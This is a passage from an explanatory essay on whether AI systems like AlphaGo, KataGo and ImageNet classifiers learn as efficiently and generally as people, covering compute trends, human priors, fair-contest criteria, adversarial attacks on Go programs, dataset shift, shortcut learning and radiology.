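The compute needed for a fixed ImageNet score then fell quickly. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 a network called EfficientNet could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. It needed about half as many operations per photograph and 4 passes through the photographs instead of 90. The saving would have been a factor of 30 if they had stopped training AlexNet after 62 passes, when it had almost reached its final accuracy. Over the same period, Moore's law, the trend towards denser and cheaper chips, would have cut the cost of computing by a factor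 of 11.

The score they held fixed was a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, far below the 94.9% achieved by the person whose score is used as the human figure. For a harder target of 92.9%, they estimate a roughly tenfold saving. In a public contest to reach the same target as cheaply as possible, the price of a training run fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. That fall also reflects cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips.

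Hernandez and Brown also estimate that AlphaZero needed one-eighth as much compute as AlphaGo Zero to reach the same level at Go. This probably overstates the reduction. They start from an estimate that AlphaGo Zero used 4.4 times as much compute as AlphaZero, which fits only AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. But DeepMind compared AlphaZero with a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, and by the estimates above, that run used less than half of AlphaZero's total compute.

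### Whether falling costs answer the objection

KataGo and EfficientNet refute one version of the argument about engineering effort. By 2019, critics could no longer dismiss superhuman Go on the grounds that only a company with thousands of special chips could produce it, as they could have in 2017.

These savings in compute are weaker evidence that machines had come to learn as efficiently as people. KataGo used about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's compute but played about a fifth as many games. Its 4.2 million games still equal 77 human careers of 54,750 games each. Since Chollet's formula leaves out compute, most of the saving would not improve KataGo's score.

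Some of the saving also came from knowledge that Wu supplied. Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 positions with ladders, the long chases that AlphaGo Zero had also been slow to learn. It still made mistakes late in training, and they suspect it memorised particular cases because its convolutional layers were badly suited to the general rule. KataGo didn't have to discover the rule in the same way, because Wu's software worked out the ladders and gave the network the answer.

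Figures for a final training run also leave out the research that reduced the resources it needed. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that they count only final runs, not development. EfficientNet's designers relied partly on an automated search through possible designs, which used more compute before the final run. Wu could build on everything that DeepMind, Facebook and the Leela Zero volunteers had published.

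The cost of training a system does not determine how general it is. A program that could only play Go would be just as narrow if it cost a dollar to train as if it cost a million. KataGo is slightly broader than its predecessors, because one network can play on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19 and under several sets of rules. But its developer, Wu, already knew about these variations and trained the network on them.

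The best argument for connecting savings in compute with general capability is that many of the savings came from methods that aren't tied to one task. Researchers had already used something like KataGo's whole-board technique to classify images, and Hernandez and Brown attribute most of the progress on ImageNet to ideas that could help with other tasks. If such methods let programs learn every new skill with little compute, it would matter much less that each trained program was narrow. However, Hernandez and Brown call it an open question whether the trend extends beyond popular and successful areas of research, and say that the same techniques might bring only small gains on some reasoning tasks. The benefits may not even carry over between board games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) took several ideas from KataGo but warns that their usefulness depends on the game, since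 the best way to divide compute between finishing more games and searching more positions may differ between Go and chess.

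## What has to be counted on the human side

If critics count the engineers' work behind AlphaGo, it seems only fair to count the evolution of Lee Sedol's brain, his upbringing and schooling, and the centuries other people spent working out how to play. The total could easily be larger for Lee than for AlphaGo. This is a serious objection, and the answer depends on how much each of these things contributes to a person's skill at Go.

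### The computation behind evolution

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it might take to train a "transformative" AI. Evolution was one of six biological comparisons she used, according to Ahuja and Schmidt (2023). For that comparison, she estimated the computation of all animals from the first ones with neurons to modern humans.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation. She assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ individuals were alive at any time. Together they performed about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10,000 each. She took the billion years of evolution as roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is

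10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

That is about 4 × 10¹⁷ times the estimate for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. Sempere argues that even this may be too low, because repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment.

The total for a single lifetime is much smaller than the total for evolution. Suppose a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a guess that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Over 30 years that comes to about 10²⁴ operations, only four times the computation in AlphaGo Zero's long run. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* explains that counting only a lifetime assumes intelligence comes mostly from learning, while counting evolution assumes the harder part was arriving at the brain's initial structure and its way of learning.

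If evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP is added to Lee's side, it must also be added to the machine's side, where it cancels out, because DeepMind's engineers and the people whose games AlphaGo studied have evolved brains too. Evolution also produced sight, walking and speech, and nobody knows what share of that computation to assign to Go. Most importantly, the amount of computation doesn't measure how much useful information a person inherited from it.

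### How much the genome can carry

Whatever people inherit biologically has to pass almost entirely through their genes. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, each of which is one of four chemical letters and so carries 2 bits. Its capacity is therefore

3,000,000,000 × 2 / 8 = 750 million bytes, or 750 megabytes,

slightly more than fits on a CD. This is an upper limit on what genes can contribute to the mind, because the same genome also has to build the rest of the body.

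A full wiring diagram of the brain would be far too large to fit in the genome. If the brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and it takes 36 bits to name the neuron at the end of each connection, the diagram would fill about 450 terabytes, or 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* that genes must contain rules for building circuits, since they can't list the connections one by one. They compare this to lossy compression, which makes a file smaller by discarding detail.

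Anthony Zador, a co-author, had used the same limit in an argument that partly supports the objection. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, claimed that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than clever learning, and that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains. If the same is true of people, some of what looks like efficient human learning is due to brain structure present at birth.

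The genome is too small to hold detailed knowledge of many subjects, and Chollet points out that natural selection can only encode information that affects survival or reproduction and stays true over very long periods. Go is a few thousand years old, and skill at it has hardly affected who survived. People must therefore inherit practically no knowledge of Go itself, and whatever they inherit that helps them learn the game must be more general.

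### A video game without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such general knowledge helps players. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, fetches a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout, goal and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

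| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of recognisable objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As above, but every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
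| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues masked together | 20 | 40 |

(The version in which every platform looks different builds on the one with a confusing background.)

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people did. With all the visual cues masked, people took eleven times as long as in the original and moved around almost at random. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues more than doubled the pay to encourage people to continue. The average time of 20 minutes may therefore understate how hard this version was.

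To check that the new graphics weren't simply more complicated, the researchers tested a learning program on a smaller game. Disguising the objects made no significant difference to the program's performance, but it needed nearly twice as many moves when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional layers, which build in the assumption that similar patterns mean similar things.

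These results support the objection because they show that people's speed at a new game depends heavily on what they already know. But that knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole gap between people and programs. In an even simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million. If hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold there too, they would need 33,000, and the program would still need about 120 times as many. This is a rough calculation across two different games, and later programs learned much faster than the one from 2018. Even with the cues hidden, the players still knew how gravity and arrow keys work, and that games have goals.

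The experiment also does not separate what people inherit from what they learn as children. Dubey and colleagues cite research finding that infants have a basic notion of an object by two months, but do not recognise particular objects quickly until 18 to 24 months. The knowledge that mattered most in the game tended to be the kind that appears earliest. Some of it may be inborn, but a two-year-old has also had thousands of hours of practice at seeing, which counts as experience.

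Prior knowledge can also be a handicap. In another game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, missing rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Teachers, books and other players

A person who takes up Go can learn from teachers, collections of standard openings and the recorded games of professionals. No beginner could rediscover all of this knowledge alone. Beginners still have to study it, and the hours of study count as experience, but they don't have to repeat the work of the players who discovered it.

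The original AlphaGo drew on the same culture, as it started from 160,000 games between strong human players. AlphaGo Zero learned without those games and had to discover what a student can get from a book, so it is the better test of this part of the objection.

Champions also come from a large population. If ten million people each play 100 games a year, that makes 500 million games a year, since each game has two players. This is about a hundred times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day training run. If all of those games counted as Lee Sedol's experience, he would have had far more practice than the program.

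Most of those games taught Lee nothing, because he never saw them and nobody recorded them. The population of players mainly made it likely that someone with unusual talent would turn up, which is a fair reason not to treat Lee as a typical human learner. But developers also choose the best of many attempts, and DeepMind tried many networks before it settled on those that played in Seoul. The ImageNet comparison also involved selection, on a tiny scale, because the published human figure came from the better of two people.

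Much of the confusion comes from mixing up the information a learner receives with the work others did to produce it. Chollet's formula counts only the information. It includes Lee's lessons and AlphaGo's handcrafted inputs, but not the centuries of Go theory behind the lessons or the years engineers spent designing the inputs. Anyone who counts work instead has to include those centuries for Lee, and also for AlphaGo if it learned from human games.

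It is inconsistent, and unfair to AlphaGo, to count its engineers' years of work but only Lee's lessons. Etzioni's remark that machine learning is 99% human work can lead to this mistake. Training a Go professional also takes a great deal of human work, so the size of the engineering team doesn't by itself show that AlphaGo learned less efficiently.

### How general human priors are

Chollet answers the point about evolution by applying his idea of developer-aware generalisation to people, treating evolution as the developer. Our ancestors never played the piano or solved linear algebra problems, yet people today learn to do both. Our ancestors never played Go either, whereas AlphaGo's engineers knew exactly which game it would play and built the program for it.

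This answer works well against the claim that evolution did for Lee what DeepMind did for AlphaGo. Evolution gave Lee nothing like the input planes for ladders, or the exact rules that let AlphaGo Zero calculate the result of any move. He had to learn the rules and the ladders, using abilities that would have served him just as well in another game.

Human priors help people play Go. Chollet accepts a theory from developmental psychology, Core Knowledge, that people are born with assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and simple geometry, including what is inside or outside something else. A Go player can use all four. Connected stones act as a single object, the opponent has intentions, the player has to count a group's liberties, and territory is whatever lies inside a border. People invented Go and kept playing it, presumably in part because it suits the way they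 think.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes a thought experiment by Yann LeCun in which a device scrambles the million or so fibres of the optic nerve in a fixed but random order. All the information still reaches the brain, but neighbouring fibres no longer carry neighbouring points of the picture. LeCun is sure that the person would never learn to see as well, even if the device were implanted in infancy. If he is right, human vision relies on an assumption much like the one engineers build into convolutional networks.

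The same trick would work on a Go board. Suppose a screen showed the 361 points in a fixed random arrangement, but the rules still followed the original connections between them. A professional's sense of good shape would be useless, and even a beginner would find it very hard to see which stones were connected. AlphaGo's convolutional layers would also work less well. A network with no built-in assumptions about space would play no worse than before, though it would probably have been a poor player already.

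Chollet observes that people are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a flat surface, but do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow when asked to find the longest route. He concludes that human intelligence is general only across the sort of tasks people encounter, and that human skill at navigating in two dimensions could count either as knowledge or as part of the ability to learn.

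So the contrast between general human priors and specific machine priors depends partly on what counts as general. A reasonable test is whether built-in structure also helps with tasks that did not shape it. The human notion of an object easily passes, and AlphaGo's ladder inputs fail. Convolution also passes, since researchers developed it for images and it turned out to work for Go. Chollet's answer is therefore strongest against the original AlphaGo, with its 48 input planes. Against AlphaGo Zero, it applies to the rules and scoring but much less to the network's design.

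Yampolskiy goes further and denies that people have general intelligence. He suggests that a system combining the narrow programs of 2020 would outperform any individual person on average across all possible problems. That may be true, but someone would have to collect and join the programs, and the combined system might still be unable to learn a task that none of them covered. A person's skill at Go can be better evidence of general ability than a program's even if people can't learn everything.

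### The terms of a fair contest

Even if everyone agreed on what to count, a match between a person and a program would rarely be equal. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, distinguish seven ways in which such a contest can be fair or unfair. Applied to AlphaGo's match against Lee, they look like this:

| Kind of fairness | What both sides would need | AlphaGo against Lee |
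|---|---|---|
| Input | The same view of the game | Nearly equal, as a person entered Lee's moves |
| Output | The same ways to act | Nearly equal, as a person placed AlphaGo's stones |
| Experience | The same amount of practice | AlphaGo had far more |
| Knowledge | The same access to recorded knowledge | Both drew on human games, but Lee had seen few of AlphaGo's |
| Compute | The same computing power | 48 TPUs against one brain, which are hard to compare |
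| Psychological | The same exposure to fear and tiredness | Only Lee could feel pressure |
| Common sense | The same knowledge of the world | Only Lee had it, but it is of little use in Go |

Input and output matter much more in video games. When DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players in private matches, it could see the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides. DeepMind then made it move its view around the map as a person does, and it lost a live match to one of the two players. One match isn't enough to establish that the change caused the defeat, but the result illustrates why critics cared about the interface.

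People apply only some of these standards to each other. According to Canaan and colleagues, contests between people usually have rules about input and output, such as weight divisions and bans on certain substances. But spectators usually count it as skill when someone knows more openings than their opponent, calculates further ahead or copes better with stress, though they may call the same advantages unfair in a machine.

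Attempts to remove every advantage the machine has soon become absurd. Deep Blue had a stored library of openings, so one could give Kasparov the same library, and then extra boards for trying out moves. Eventually he would have a copy of the program, and the same algorithm would choose the moves for both sides. One could instead forbid the machine everything that looks like mere calculation, but then no program could win. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair opponent would have to be more or less a flesh-and-blood human who had lived a human life, and that nobody can infer human-level intelligence from success in any single game.

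A comparison between people and programs only has to be fair in the ways that matter to the question being asked. AlphaGo's extra practice matters a great deal when comparing how well it and people learn Go, but not when comparing how well they play. The Atari tests that limit programs to two hours of play control for experience, although people still bring their common sense to them. To equalise prior knowledge, Chollet recommends tests that need only the four kinds of Core Knowledge and avoid language, learned symbols such as arrows, and familiar categories such as cats and dogs.

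### Whose level counts as human level

Fletcher and Khan (2026) also point out, in *Pathways to AGI*, that a claim to match humans could refer to the best person at a task, a randomly chosen person or an average of everyone. AlphaGo played against the best players. The ImageNet programs were compared with one trained volunteer, who was neither a champion nor a typical member of the public.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to measure difficulty against the whole population of the world. If a share p of all people would succeed at a question, its level is

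L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in a thousand can answer is at level 3.

Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity on such questions. The researchers therefore took results from five existing sources, including international school tests, and used large language models to estimate how the whole world would do, allowing for differences such as age, schooling and language. To check the method, they had the models predict the results of everyone who took a test from the results of one group, such as younger participants.

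The predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average on a set of reasoning puzzles, but by 12 to 16 points on school mathematics and science tests from many countries. On those school tests, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the actual results, while the groups' own unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83, so using the language models seems to have made the predictions worse. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that errors grow with cultural distance, a serious weakness in a method meant to cover the whole world.

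They also found that the same rating can mean very different levels of difficulty for different abilities. The existing scales they used assumed a base of 10 for every ability, meaning that each extra level would cut the share of people who succeed to a tenth. The estimated base was about 32 for volume, which is roughly how much material a task involves, and about 5 for knowledge. For comprehension it was close to 1, so questions with a higher rating were hardly any harder for people.

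The Go and ImageNet results look more impressive in one respect when they are compared with the abilities of everyone in the world. Most people can't play Go at all, so even the weak programs of the 1990s played better than the average person. On a base-10 scale, beating the best of 8 billion people is close to level 10. Someone with no training in the 1,000 ImageNet categories would probably make many more mistakes than the volunteer did, partly because so many of the categories are dog breeds.

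A success rate for the whole population depends both on how hard a skill is to learn and on how many people have tried to learn it. Most people who can't play Go have never been taught, and could learn the rules in an afternoon. To compare AlphaGo with people as learners, a scale would have to measure how much teaching and practice an ordinary beginner needs to reach each level, rather than the share of people who have already reached it.

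## How the systems perform outside the conditions they were built for

If engineers obtain a skill by preparing a system for one test, the system should perform worse when conditions change, and people who learned the same task with general abilities should cope better. This prediction has held up well for Go. For photographs, it held for the programs of the 2010s, but newer programs trained on far more data have closed much of the gap with people.

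### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues searched for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, called an adversary, to beat it. The adversary learned in much the same way as KataGo, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

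The team's first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules used for computer Go then gave KataGo nothing for a large area that still contained a few of the adversary's stones. The adversary, trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without tree search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

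They then trained a new adversary against the repaired KataGo, using 14% of KataGo's training compute. This one found a weakness in the play itself. It lets KataGo build a large group of stones that closes into a ring, and then surrounds and captures the ring. It also worked against KataGo without the repair:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
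| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations per move. Running ten million takes more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. More simulations helped KataGo, but not enough to make it safe.

The adversary is a bad Go player, even though it beats KataGo, which can beat professionals. Tony Wang, a novice, beat the adversary by 65.5 and 36.5 points in the two games that the team published on its *Human games* page.

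People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, was one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. After studying the adversary's games, he played without computer help and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest available on the KGS server at the time. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. A top professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

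Other Go systems share KataGo's weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though a player that weak should win none. Pelrine won six of his nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 simulations.

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captured the ring. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested a reason in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online article about the attack. A convolutional network has to pass information about liberties from stone to stone to judge whether a group is safe. A simple rule for adding up the liberties could work for an ordinary group but count the same ones more than once when the stones form a closed loop. Wu thought such a rule would work in more than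 99.9% of cases, so training would rarely correct it. He was over 70% confident that something like this was happening.

A person who can count the liberties of a small group can also count those of a ring, and experts can easily teach novices to defend against the attack. KataGo trained on millions of games but apparently learned a rule that fits the positions that usually came up. This roughly fits Chollet's argument, although his lookup table was a much cruder mechanism.

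### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with a ring attack in progress. The original adversary's win rate fell until it won none of 50 games in one test. But after more training of its own, the adversary won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Wu's defence and two others. For the second defence, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which can link distant points on the board directly. They then trained new adversaries against each finished defence. The win rates below are from games in which the defending program ran 65,536 simulations per move.

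| Defence | Won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Extra practice with ring positions (KataGo in May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A transformer instead of a convolutional network | 78% |

All three adversaries used rings. The rings differed in shape and in the stones inside them, but in ways that hardly matter to a human player. The defended programs had learned to handle the kinds of ring they had practised against, but each new kind could still beat them.

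The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation, because a network without convolutional layers had the same weakness. At a lower search setting, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played against it before. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays an opponent with the same misjudgement may never learn to correct it.

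Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, 2024). On 24 recorded games from the original attack, it lowered the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But they didn't train a new adversary against it, the step that defeated the other defences. They also trained it on a million games between strong human players, so its improvement doesn't show that self-play with a better network would be enough.

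The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary with less than 5% of the defender's compute. It won 81% of its games when the defender ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when the defender ran 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program fully. That would be another example of gaining skill through more experience, since the program would need separate practice for variations that a person handles as one idea.

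None of this means people have caught up with Go programs in normal play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, but he received a two-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with that advantage. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts the head start at about 18 points and reports that he won the second game by playing a standard opening of more than 50 moves without error, then cutting a large group in two.

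The best player in the world needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo at ordinary Go, while a strong amateur who knew about the rings could give a similar program nine stones and still win. The comparison is loose, because the two programs were different versions and Wu has since trained KataGo on ring positions, but a single rating can't describe a program whose strength varies this much between kinds of position.

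### How one volunteer set the human score on ImageNet

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the volunteer behind the 5.1% human error rate practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. The volunteer with the 12.0% error rate practised on only 100 and then labelled 258.

For a sample of 1,500, the usual 95% margin of error is

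1.96 × √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) = 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points in either direction. Microsoft's first "superhuman" result, 4.94%, is well within that margin. Its 3.57% in December 2015 is outside it, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error in 2017 as 2.25%.

Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of the volunteer's mistakes to confusion between similar categories, such as breeds of dog, and another 24% to not noticing that the right category was among the 1,000 options. The program they tested had more trouble than the volunteer with small or thin objects and with colour-filtered photographs.

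The official labels are also unreliable. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), five people assessed each proposed label for the 50,000 photographs that developers use to check their programs, and 3,163 of the photographs, or about 6%, ended up with no acceptable label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that in nearly a third of the photographs with several objects, the official label does not name the object that people would most likely pick as the main one. Classifiers still often gave the official label for these photographs, so some of their accuracy comes from learning how ImageNet's creators labelled pictures, which does not help elsewhere.

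Better labels change the scores in both directions. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) compared 57 leading networks and found that each extra point of accuracy on the official labels came with only about 0.58 points on the reassessed ones. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), experts examined the remaining mistakes of top classifiers and judged that nearly half weren't mistakes, while about 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer.

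Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a more careful comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They trained five people for the task and accepted any correct label for a photograph. Only the newest programs of 2020 matched the best of the five people, so by this measure the claim of human-level image recognition was about five years early. Even then, people were about 4 percentage points more accurate than the best program on the 590 object categories, which exclude animals.

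### New photographs of familiar things

A classifier can also do well by fitting the peculiarities of one set of photographs. To find out how much this mattered, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They reported in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) that classifiers allowed one guess per photograph lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, about as much as the field had gained in five years.

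However, the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. If developers had merely tuned their programs to the old test photographs, the highest scorers should have lost the most accuracy, but they kept their lead. Years of competition on one test had therefore produced real improvements in recognising that type of photograph.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a less damaging explanation for most of the drop in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Recht's team had chosen photographs by how often people agreed with the label, but a few people's votes give only a rough measure of that, so some difficult photographs were included by chance and made the new test harder. Correcting for this explained all but 3.6 of the 11.7 points that classifiers lost on average. Yet the people in Shankar's experiment did equally well on the old and new photographs, so whatever made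 the new ones harder for programs did not make them harder for people.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) made a much bigger change in *ObjectNet*. They paid people to photograph objects at home from unusual angles, in unusual positions and against unusual backgrounds, such as a chair lying on its side or a hammer on a bed. The accuracy of leading classifiers fell by 40 to 45 points. Ali Borji argued in 2020 that part of this drop was unfair, because many of the pictures contained other objects. When he cropped the pictures to the intended object, the classifiers did better, but their accuracy still fell a great deal.

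Since then, researchers have trained networks on hundreds of millions of pictures with captions from the internet. OpenAI introduced one of these networks, CLIP, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). Meta followed with a stronger one in *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Neither needed training on ImageNet's own labelled photographs to get these scores, which allow one guess per photograph:

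| Network | ImageNet | Recht's new photographs | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, a 2015 design | 76.2% | 64.3% | 32.6% |
| CLIP, 2021 | 76.2% | 70.1% | 72.3% |
| Perception Encoder, 2025 | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% |

ResNet-101 and CLIP have the same ImageNet score, but CLIP is almost 40 points better on ObjectNet. The original score therefore said very little about how a network would cope with a chair on its side. The 2025 network loses only about 5 points on Recht's photographs, and its ObjectNet score is higher than its ImageNet score. (ObjectNet shares only 113 categories with ImageNet, so the columns aren't equally difficult.)

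This is a real gain for recognising chairs, but how much it shows about general ability depends on which internet pictures were in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) tested this for drawings by removing drawings, paintings and similar pictures from a large training collection and training CLIP-style networks on the remaining natural photographs. These networks did much worse at recognising objects in drawings. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise beyond photographs came from having seen drawings in training. In Chollet's terms, the developers had added experience, so the test contained little that was new to the system.

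### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of such failures in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a rule that works on the usual test but fails under more demanding conditions. A network that has seen cows only on grass may rely on the grass, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. An ordinary test can't reveal this, because its pictures come from the same source as the training pictures and also show cows on grass.

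Researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network labelled these pictures correctly, but when the researchers moved the shapes, it labelled them by position, because nothing in the training pictures showed that the labels depended on shape.

Animals take shortcuts as well. Geirhos and colleagues retell an experiment in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be telling similar colours apart, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. Geirhos's team advises researchers not to credit a network with a sophisticated ability when a shortcut would explain its score, much as psychologists avoid reading human thoughts into animals.

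Image recognition networks can rely on shortcuts, such as identifying objects by texture instead of shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested this with pictures that combined one object's outline with another's surface, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that named one of the two objects, people's matched the outline about 96% of the time, while a standard ImageNet network's did so 22% of the time. The network would usually call the cat picture an elephant. Texture is a good clue in ImageNet photographs, so the network could do well in training without learning much about shape.

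Game programs have similar problems. DeepMind's Atari program was called "human-level" based on its play on a screen with one fixed set of colours. George found that slightly changing the screen's brightness, which doesn't affect people, made the program play much worse at Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks.

Larger networks rely less on some of these shortcuts. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. The best networks equalled or beat people on most of them. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, which probably lowered their scores, but the networks had clearly improved. They still got different pictures wrong than people did. In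 2023, a Google network with 22 billion adjustable numbers chose the outline over the texture 87% of the time.

The general-purpose models of 2025 still took shortcuts, though of a different kind. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal. Leading models counted the stripes or legs nearly perfectly in the original pictures, but correctly in about 17% of the altered ones. They apparently gave the number they had learned from other pictures and text. Newer models may do better on these particular pictures, especially since developers now know about them.

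### Radiology

Medical images are a practical test, because hospitals differ in their machines, patients and procedures. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 2012 ImageNet paper, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that neural networks would be better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

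Two years later, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested how well such a network transfers between hospitals (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*). They measured its accuracy as the chance that it gives a higher score to an X-ray with pneumonia than to one without, so guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.931 at the two institutions that had supplied the training X-rays and 0.815 at a third.

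A likely shortcut for detecting pneumonia was to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. A network could correctly identify, more than 99.9% of the time, which of the first two institutions an X-ray came from. Pneumonia appeared in about 34% of the X-rays from one and 1% from the other, so the source was a good predictor of the disease at those two institutions but would not help at a new hospital.

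Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had reached specialist-level accuracy on stored images before nurses began using it in clinics in Thailand. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes its use in 11 of them. The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images for low quality, often because the nurses had to take them in rooms that weren't dark enough. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when they showed no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also caused long waits.

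The classifier wasn't the main difficulty there. In a later study of nine Thai clinics, it was about 95% accurate on the patients it assessed. Other programs have also done well outside the laboratory. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists who used AI to screen for breast cancer detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work.

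Hinton's prediction about radiologists' jobs was wrong. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and the average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015 (Mousa, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, 2025). The New York Times reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025) that the Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only analyzing images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

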